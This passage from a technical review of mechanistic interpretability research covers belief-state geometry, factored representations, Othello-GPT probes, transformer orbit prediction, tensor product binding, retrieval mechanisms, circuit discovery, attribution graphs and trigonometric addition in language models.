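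| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A A | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| A B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| a long run of A | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The sum is a good approximation for short sequences, but it gives overconfident estimates when the same token keeps appearing. In one-layer transformers, the activations between attention and the MLP layer formed a fractal that matched the sum and differed from the final fractal. The MLP layer then transformed it into the exact geometry.

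As the theory also predicted, the attention weights fell with distance at about the expected rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that the head added for the three tokens pointed toward the corners of a triangle. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction changes sign at each step. A single head can't produce these sign changes because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, one-head transformers did worse on such data and represented the belief states incompletely, while two-head transformers solved the problem by using heads that wrote in opposite directions and alternated.

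This is stronger evidence than a successful regression because it identifies the operations that build the geometry. However, it covers only one layer and one family of processes, and the match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues describe what the MLP layer achieves but not how its neurons do it.

### Five hidden variables at once

Tracking one variable with three states is easy, but text depends on many variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested how a transformer handles several variables. They ran five small processes in parallel, three Mess3 processes with three possible outputs each and two other processes with four each. Each combination of outputs became one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only arbitrary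 token numbers, and the numbers themselves did not show that each token combined five outputs.

Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint representation stores a number for every combination of states. These 3⁵ = 243 numbers must add up to 1, so they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores a separate belief state for each process. Each belief state varies in two dimensions, so all five need only 10. If the processes are independent given the tokens, the factored representation loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. The factored world hypothesis is that transformers tend to learn factored representations, with each factor in its own subspace at right angles to the others, even when a joint representation would be more accurate.

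Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations takes 10 dimensions if the representation is factored and 135 if it is joint. The network needed about 100 at first, but this number dropped sharply early in training and levelled off at 11. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions behaved similarly, which suggests that lack of space did not cause the result.

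The researchers found each factor's subspace by varying one process's outputs while holding the other four fixed. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP layer. Factoring also appeared when each process depended on the outputs of those before it, which the theory allows as long as the tokens account for the dependence.

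In terms of the coloured shapes example, training produced the equivalent of separate colour and shape features rather than a "red square" feature. Each factor was a continuous two-dimensional region, not a sparse feature. The network used every region on every input, and nearby points in a region represented similar predictions. A method that looks for rarely active directions assumes the wrong form for such a region.

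### When factoring costs accuracy

The researchers then made the factored form inaccurate by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. A simpler example shows why this works. Suppose two independent yes-or-no variables are each equally likely to be yes, and a token reports both but is replaced with a random one half the time. After a token reporting "yes, yes", the probability that both are yes is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.125. Each variable taken separately is yes with probability 0.75, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives "no, no" a probability of 0.0625, half its true value. The variables are no longer independent given the token, because a random replacement removes the information about both at once.

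At every noise level, the networks' representations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but at higher noise levels the networks gradually added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring.

Although the order of events is clear, the early collapse might be ordinary learning in stages, with no special preference for factors. Deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and knowing each factor separately probably gives most of the improvement in prediction. The practical consequence is similar either way. If data had thirty independent variables with three values each, a joint representation would need about 200 trillion dimensions and a factored one 60, so a large model would almost have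 to use the factored one. It is unknown whether the variables behind real text are close enough to independent for this to apply. Recurrent networks also learned factored representations, but the number of dimensions was less clear-cut in larger ones.

### A hidden variable planted in text

These data look nothing like language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while an added variable influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it kept its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. Each state had its own direction, taken from a sparse autoencoder, and Jerpelea added that direction to the model's activations while the state was active. The eight directions were unrelated to one another,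 so only the movement between states connected them in a ring.

Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. An ideal observer with access to the writing model and the rules of the ring could identify the current state 76.2% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A linear readout of the new transformer's activations identified it correctly 57.7% of the time and matched the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49.

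Comparisons with two control models show how much of this depends on the ring. The first control, trained on documents without the added variable, matched the ideal probabilities poorly. The second was trained on documents in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the ring documents, its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy was 52%. Most of the original model's R² therefore comes from recognising the current state by its effect on the words, and the remaining 0.08 plausibly comes from having learned which states can follow which. Before the variable's first move, when that knowledge can't help, the second control did as well as the original model.

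Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states lie on a ring inside the network, separately from whether the network tracks their probabilities. The average activations for the states did form a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because activations just after a move still carry traces of the previous state. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces alone would pull neighbouring averages together.

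When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first move, the ring vanished from the two main directions of variation. A search for any plane containing a circle still found one, which explained 38% of the variance between the eight averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best, while in both controls it ranked near the middle. However, 38% is only modestly above the average over all orders, which must be two sevenths, or about 29%. The result is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one ring and one set of directions, and Jerpelea didn't intervene on the ring to test whether the network uses it.

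### Curved beliefs in Llama

When a variable is planted, the experimenter chooses it. Researchers have also looked for belief geometry in the pretrained model Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B data with known hidden variables. The data were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the hidden variables were the distribution's mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

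As the mean rose from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a smooth curve. Changing the spread moved them along another curve. Linear probes could identify the mean at every layer, but a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean.

The usual way to steer the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500 is to add half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value. So even when a probe reads a variable well, adding the probe's direction may change other variables too.

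Curvature is consistent with the linear encoding found in the Mess3 experiments. An even mixture of two normal distributions with distant means has two peaks, so it is not a normal distribution. Normal distributions with different means therefore lie on a curve in the space of probabilities, and a perfectly linear encoding of those probabilities would be curved too. Simple accounts do not as easily explain why adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread failed to reproduce the activations when both changed. The factored world hypothesis makes no clear prediction here, because mean and spread are not separate processes that each produce part of a token.

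Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An observer who assumed the distribution never changes would estimate the mean at only about 336 after another hundred numbers. The model adjusted much faster. It went through a phase of high uncertainty, and its spread took about 300 tokens to settle. The model therefore doesn't follow the simplest Bayesian rule, although a Bayesian observer who expected occasional switches would also adjust quickly.

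### The board inside Othello-GPT

In board games, the hidden variable is more complicated but still known exactly. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing the board. The games consist of random legal moves, so learning the rules helps the network predict them, but learning to plan does not.

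The first probes suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%, while non-linear probes got down to 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes reached over 99% accuracy from the fourth layer onward.

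The explanation is again the XOR function. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move, and no linear probe can compute that from separate directions for ownership and turn. The network represented ownership linearly, but the researchers had probed for color. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe for ownership works even on a one-layer version of the network.

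Researchers also tested whether the network uses the board state encoded in its activations. When they edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is much better evidence that the network uses the encoded board state than the probe's accuracy is.

### A bag of heuristics

On the "bag of heuristics" reading, Othello-GPT computes the board it uses by combining a great many local rules, and has no general procedure for turning discs over. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found in 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, that follows one such rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule applies to one part of one line, and it doesn't check who owned the discs. It is often right, and other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

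The architecture gives some reason to expect this. A transformer can't compute each board position from the previous one in a single pass, as a person would, because its early layers can't use what its later layers computed about earlier positions. It has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves within a few layers.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to every MLP neuron, with the contents of the squares and the latest move as inputs. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their trees, layer by layer, kept the network's accuracy high, but removing the neurons greatly reduced it.

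A more specific test used pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern. For squares outside the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern was present, and in 0.76% of cases where only the other pattern was present. The neurons are thus fairly specific, but the network usually still predicted the move, so it must have other ways to do so. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow rules of this kind.

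The network can both represent the board and rely on heuristics, since the heuristics are how it computes the board state. However, describing these heuristics takes much longer than stating the rules of Othello. Someone who expected the network to compute the board state with a short program would therefore have been wrong about the algorithm, even though the network does represent that variable.

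### Decodable structure that a network doesn't rely on

Activations can contain a correct board along with much else, such as the order of the moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that probes can't show which of these a network relies on. They instead train the network a little further on a new task and see how it generalises. They assign 0 or 1 at random to each board position and train on a small sample. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should then get the same output, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They score the network on both, with a maximum of 1 for each.

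On the first measure, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one starting from random weights scored 0.708. On the second, they scored 0.624 and 0.843 respectively. So training on Othello had not made the transformer treat the board as the natural basis for a new task. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. A network trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

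These results are consistent with the probes and the edits to Othello-GPT. A probe trained on many games can learn to pick out the board from everything else in the activations, but a network adapting to a few examples lacks that guidance and may rely on anything in them. A network can therefore represent the board correctly and use it to predict the next move, yet score poorly because other information outweighs the board. The test is still useful because networks that scored better were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as which player has more discs.

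### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

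The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this imperfectly, with the best linear readout of a coordinate from the token embeddings reaching an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances. In a simpler one-dimensional test, doubling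 the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using continuous coordinates removed this problem, but the network still didn't settle on Newton's method. One can also predict an orbit without computing a force, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it, as Kepler's laws allow. When the network was given 100 positions, linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

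Liu and colleagues then let the network see only two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions supply everything except the acceleration, so the network has to compute it. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network with the longer view nevertheless made better predictions, because fitting many points averages out noise. Newton's law is more general, but the training task rewarded only accurate positions on orbits like those already seen.

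The values of about 0.9 show that a probe's score is hard to interpret alone. The force and the ellipse both depend on the same orbit, so a probe will partly recover either one from a network that computes the other. Only the comparison between networks suggested which quantity each mainly relied on. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the network's internal representation of the force would change the planet's predicted path.

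## How networks record which item fills which position

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words. If a network represented a sentence by adding one vector per word, it would represent both sentences identically. Language models can correctly answer questions about who is chasing whom, so their activations must also record which word fills which position. Cognitive scientists call the problem of matching items to positions the binding problem. It also arises in arithmetic, where 7 − 4 differs from 4 − 7, and in any passage that says what each of several people likes.

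Consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, a network could give each combination of word and grammatical position its own direction, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With 10,000 words and 50 positions, that takes 500,000 directions, and nothing connects the two directions for cats. A network could instead build each combination from one vector for the word and one for the position, which takes only 10,050 vectors.

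### Tensor product representations

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as a way to record which item fills which position. The items are called fillers and their positions are called roles. The outer product of each filler vector **f** and its role vector **r** is a matrix that contains every entry of **f** multiplied by every entry of **r**. The sum of these matrices represents the whole.

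For a small example, leave out the verb and let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). A slash separates the rows of each matrix:

| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | [2 0 / 1 0] | [1 1 / 3 3] | [3 1 / 4 3] |
| dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | [1 0 / 3 0] | [2 2 / 1 1] | [3 2 / 4 1] |

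The word vectors have the same sum in both sentences, but the matrices differ. To find the subject of a sentence, we multiply its matrix by (1, −1), the vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first matrix gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is cats, and the second gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), which is dogs. This step, called unbinding, is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, so adding the verb as a third role would require role vectors with at least three dimensions.

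A network's activations are vectors in arbitrary coordinates, so researchers look for this structure only up to a linear map:

h = W vec(Σ **f**ᵢ**r**ᵢᵀ) + b,

where vec writes the matrix out as one long vector.

### Replacing activations with a formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tested whether trained networks use this form. In its method, DISCOVER, the researcher first decides which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, the researcher replaces those activations with the formula's output and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of test inputs for which the whole output is still correct.

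The first experiments used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. For a recurrent network that reverses lists, a formula that gives each letter a role based on its position from both ends scored at least 99.98% in each of ten training runs. Roles based only on position from the right did nearly as well, but roles based only on position from the left did badly. A formula that gives every letter the same role also failed, as expected if the network records order.

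The two-ended roles scored above 99% on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. The formula's many adjustable numbers don't fully explain these scores, because a scheme that defines a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, compared with 21 for the two-ended scheme, and always did worse. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the formula without positions also worked fairly well.

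McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27b. They took the activation vector at the full stop, the first position where a model has processed the whole sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either the real activations or the ones the formula produced.

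For sentences with more varied grammar, the decoder did better with the formula's activations than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's activations and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure with some noise, which the formula removes. They take this as support for the view that neural networks approximate symbolic systems without exactly implementing them. However, the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can also restore details that the real activations have nearly lost.

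A decoder trained by the researchers can't show what the language model itself uses, so in a larger experiment they replaced GPT-OSS's activations with vectors computed from formulas. They did this while the model worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. The replacement covered every layer and every token after the fixed instructions, so the model had to produce its answer from the substitutes. With the best roles, average accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the model's normal accuracy. Under these roles, each token's vector encodes all the earlier tokens in the input as well as the token itself. Formulas in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse.

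### Moving an adjective

If the whole is a sum of pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without changing the rest. To test this on the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added its vector for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in all six tasks was 90%.

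Because the formula spreads each word over all later tokens, these edits changed many vectors at once. Changing only the word's own vector was usually enough to replace a word, but worked much less well for moving a word to a new position. Edits that fitted the word order but not the grammar mostly failed, although they still worked in roughly 40% to 50% of cases in some conditions with relative clauses.

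Neither the substitutions nor the edits show that the network builds its pairs from shared parts. In the experiments on lists of nouns, the formula had 300 filler dimensions for 300 nouns, which is enough to store an unrelated vector for every noun in every position, as in the solution with 500,000 directions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can do this, so they also tested it on pairs that were not used to fit it.

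The researchers fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained them. If a list has three unfamiliar pairs and the network has no system for combining letters with positions, the best strategy is to place the other letters and guess the order of these three, which is right one time in six. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the small networks, for all seven language models and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. It failed to generalise on artificial encodings that the researchers had built without shared parts. These results are the paper's strongest evidence for role and filler vectors rather than a long list of separate directions.

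This doesn't show that the networks themselves handle new combinations well. The researchers left out pairs only when fitting the formula, and the networks had been trained on those pairs. Earlier studies found that networks trained on a word only as a subject often make mistakes when it appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic representations only for the combinations it covers.

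### Four methods from one assumption

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that this structure explains why several interpretability methods work. One is the additive analogy, in which the difference between two vectors carries over to another pair. Writing ⟨2 1 7⟩ for a network's vector for that sequence, the formula gives

⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W vec((**f**₅ − **f**₁)**r**₂ᵀ),

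because everything else cancels. The same difference separates ⟨3 5 0⟩ from ⟨3 1 0⟩.

Three other interpretability methods can be derived similarly. Undoing W and then unbinding a role are both linear operations, so together they form a linear probe for that role. A sparse autoencoder can have one dictionary entry for each pair of filler and role. Activation patching between two sentences with different subjects subtracts one filler-role pair and adds another.

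Zhang and McCoy built all four tools from fitted formulas and compared them with the usual versions. The constructed probes did about as well as trained ones, and did badly at the same positions. The constructed autoencoders explained 96% of the variance in activations on average, slightly less than trained ones. In three language models, the effects of constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at above 0.999.

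The formula fits small networks better than language models. On six-number sequences, putting the formula's output into recurrent networks preserved the correct answer 99.97% of the time, with an R² of 0.94. For language models, Zhang and McCoy used very simple sentences, all of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They report only that R² was above 0.60, so the formula may miss up to 40% of the variance at the full stop. Some of that variance may not affect behaviour, since the formula also missed 6% in the small networks and they still almost always gave the correct answer.

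The derivations show that tensor products are sufficient to explain these methods, but not that they are necessary. All four would also work if every pair had its own unrelated direction, because they depend on adding and subtracting pairs, not on how the pairs are made. Only generalisation to unseen pairs distinguishes the two cases, and Zhang and McCoy report that their formulas passed an exploratory test of this.

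### Binding identifiers

Other researchers started from how a model answers a question about its context. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages, such as one that places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked where Bob lives. They proposed that the model adds a shared tag, a binding identifier, to the vectors of items that belong together:

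Alice + tag 1, France + tag 1, Bob + tag 2, Thailand + tag 2.

To answer, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags for people and countries are different vectors, but the model treats matching tags as a pair.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages, then used it to swap the tags on the countries in LLaMA-30b. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

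The tags also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33%. Only sufficiently large models used the tags, and the researchers found a question-answering task where the model used another mechanism.

Adding a tag to each item works here because each item has its own token position, so the model never has to add all the tagged items into one vector. If it did, the sum cats + subject + dogs + object would be the same whichever animal was the subject. When a single vector must hold several pairs, as at a full stop, the network needs something like the outer product.

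### Pointers and mixed retrieval

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model might retrieve an item by its tag. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering identifier, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind. The model stores one copy of this identifier, the address, next to the information it will use later (the payload). It places another copy, the pointer, at the token where it uses that information. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the pointer's token. An induction head also matches and copies, but it matches tokens, while a lookback matches identifiers.

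Retrieval by order works well with two or three items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 and found two further mechanisms. Their design separates the three by making each predict a different answer. Suppose the model reads

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea,

with a question about what Tim loves. In a second run, it reads

Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea,

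with a question about Ann. The researchers copy the activations at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention can only look backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes first, so it can't store anything about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a name that has "tea" stored beside it. It must first find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it. When the copied pointer referred to a word missing from the first list, the model didn't produce that word, so the activations held a pointer and not yet the answer.

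In Gemma-2-2b, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it became less precise and often pointed to neighbouring pairs, while the other two mechanisms gave a sharper signal. A simple model that added all three mechanisms together matched the language model's average probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A model using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers fitted the combined model to only two of them.

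### Rival accounts or one structure?

The tensor product formula describes what a vector contains, while lookbacks and mixed retrieval describe how attention finds an item, so these accounts mostly explain different things. An ordering identifier can serve as a role, and looking up the second item in a list then resembles unbinding the role "second". Additive tags also fit the formula. If we append a 1 to every filler and role vector, their outer product contains **f** and **r** along with all the products of their entries, and W can keep just **f** + **r**. A successful fit therefore can't distinguish tagging from multiplication when each vector holds only one pair.

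Similar role vectors might also explain the blurred positions. If the vectors for "ninth" and "tenth" point in nearly the same direction, unbinding one will also retrieve some of the item bound to the other. Feng and Steinhardt similarly found that the model confused two items whose tags were close together.

The accounts conflict about where the information is. Feng and Steinhardt could reverse an answer by changing only the tags on the items. In GPT-OSS, moving a word to a new role usually required changes at later tokens as well. But the models and tasks differ, and moving an adjective within a sentence may involve more than exchanging partners between two parallel sentences. Mixed retrieval also complicates any formula with a single set of roles. In the example above, the model can find "ale" by its place in the list, by its partner Ann or by a direct pointer, so the role of "ale" is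 not just one of these.

### How much the choice of roles decides

A researcher's choice of roles often fails when it is wrong, but a choice that succeeds may still differ from the roles the network uses. Roles that record position from both ends can perfectly imitate a network that records it only from the left, because the formula can be fitted to ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim to have found a tensor product that works for each network, not the particular one it uses. The formula also includes all the major alternative schemes for storing symbols in vectors as special cases, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme the network uses.

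The best roles also varied between experiments. At full stops, counting positions worked better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder's task was to output a grammatical analysis. For GPT-OSS's tasks, the best roles came from rules the researchers wrote for each task. In arithmetic, for example, a digit's role recorded which operators came before it. These rules gave the formula a partly analysed input, so its success doesn't explain how the model does that analysis.

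Othello-GPT allows a stricter test. Linear probes for its board use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours and empty). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds these directions from square vectors and state vectors. With 64 dimensions for the squares, this probe just rewrites the linear probes. Reducing the dimensions to 52 makes that impossible, but the probe stayed 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size cut their accuracy to 85%.

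The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, although nobody had given the probe that layout. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors. They still explained 24% when Lee and colleagues kept the same boards but replaced the network's activations with random codes, so the games themselves account for part of the pattern. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps separate vectors for squares and states. They also note that researchers have to know what structure to look for.

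That is easy for a board game and much harder for ordinary text, where a word can have a grammatical role, a place in an argument and a relation to something said pages earlier. An earlier version of DISCOVER, from 2020, learned the roles from the data, but the researchers applied it to recurrent networks on an artificial task. In every domain McCoy and colleagues studied in 2026, a short conventional program could do the task perfectly, so their results don't show how language models represent text whose structure is only partly regular.

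## Circuits and geometry found in pretrained language models

Researchers who study a model trained on ordinary text have no known algorithm or hidden variable to compare it with. They usually pick one narrow behaviour, find the components that affect it, and then try to work out what those components compute.

### Finding a circuit by patching and ablation

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave the open model Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In a second run, they gave it a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the output of one attention head or MLP layer from that run into the first. If this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component matters for the task. They repeated the test for every component and token position and found that a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers matter.

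They then tested whether this circuit is enough by itself. They replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many arithmetic prompts, which removes any information about the particular numbers (mean ablation). Let N be the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none),

where N_none is the value when every component is averaged and N_full, for the intact model, is 1. If N is 0.4 with everything averaged and 0.97 with only the circuit intact, F is 0.95. The measured value was 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. This isn't the same as getting 96% of the answers right, because a right answer that narrowly loses to a wrong one still counts almost in full.

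In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the best-known early circuit of this kind, the indirect object identification circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers removed the copying heads, other heads partly took over the copying. Merullo and colleagues later found that a larger GPT-2 uses many of the same heads both for this task and for naming the colour of an object in a list, so the heads are less specialised than the circuit's name suggests.

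In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that an ablation shows only that removing the components changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the behaviour is located in those components alone. They cite work from 2024 that found circuits were brittle on new data.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A single head or MLP layer takes part in many unrelated computations, so more recent work looks for circuits made of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

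aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for k from 1 to l.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training brings ŷ close to the real MLP output while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

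Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders on a smaller 18-layer model. When the transcoders replaced all its MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text, much of which is easier to predict.

To study one prompt, researchers add back the part of each layer's output that the features don't reproduce, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The altered model then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. For example, a feature with activation 2 adds 1 to the input of a later feature if the connection between them has weight 0.5. An attribution graph has the active features as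 nodes and these contributions as links. Pruning the less influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

The added corrections guarantee the exact match, so evidence for the graph has to come from interventions on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a shortcut, so both it and the two-step path can contribute to the same answer.

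More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement and in the real model pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

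The graph also can't explain the attention weights, because the method holds them fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows information about "Sally" arriving from the earlier mention, but not how an induction head finds that mention by matching "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the letter B arriving from the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. The older analysis of individual heads explains such cases better.

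### Addition as a clock

Addition has been studied more closely than almost anything else these models do, and three accounts of it compete. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models receive each such number as one token, so they can't simply work digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximate the vector for a number a by a linear function of nine quantities:

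a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period T, the numbers would lie on a helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, much as the small networks trained on modular addition do. For 36 + 59 this gives:

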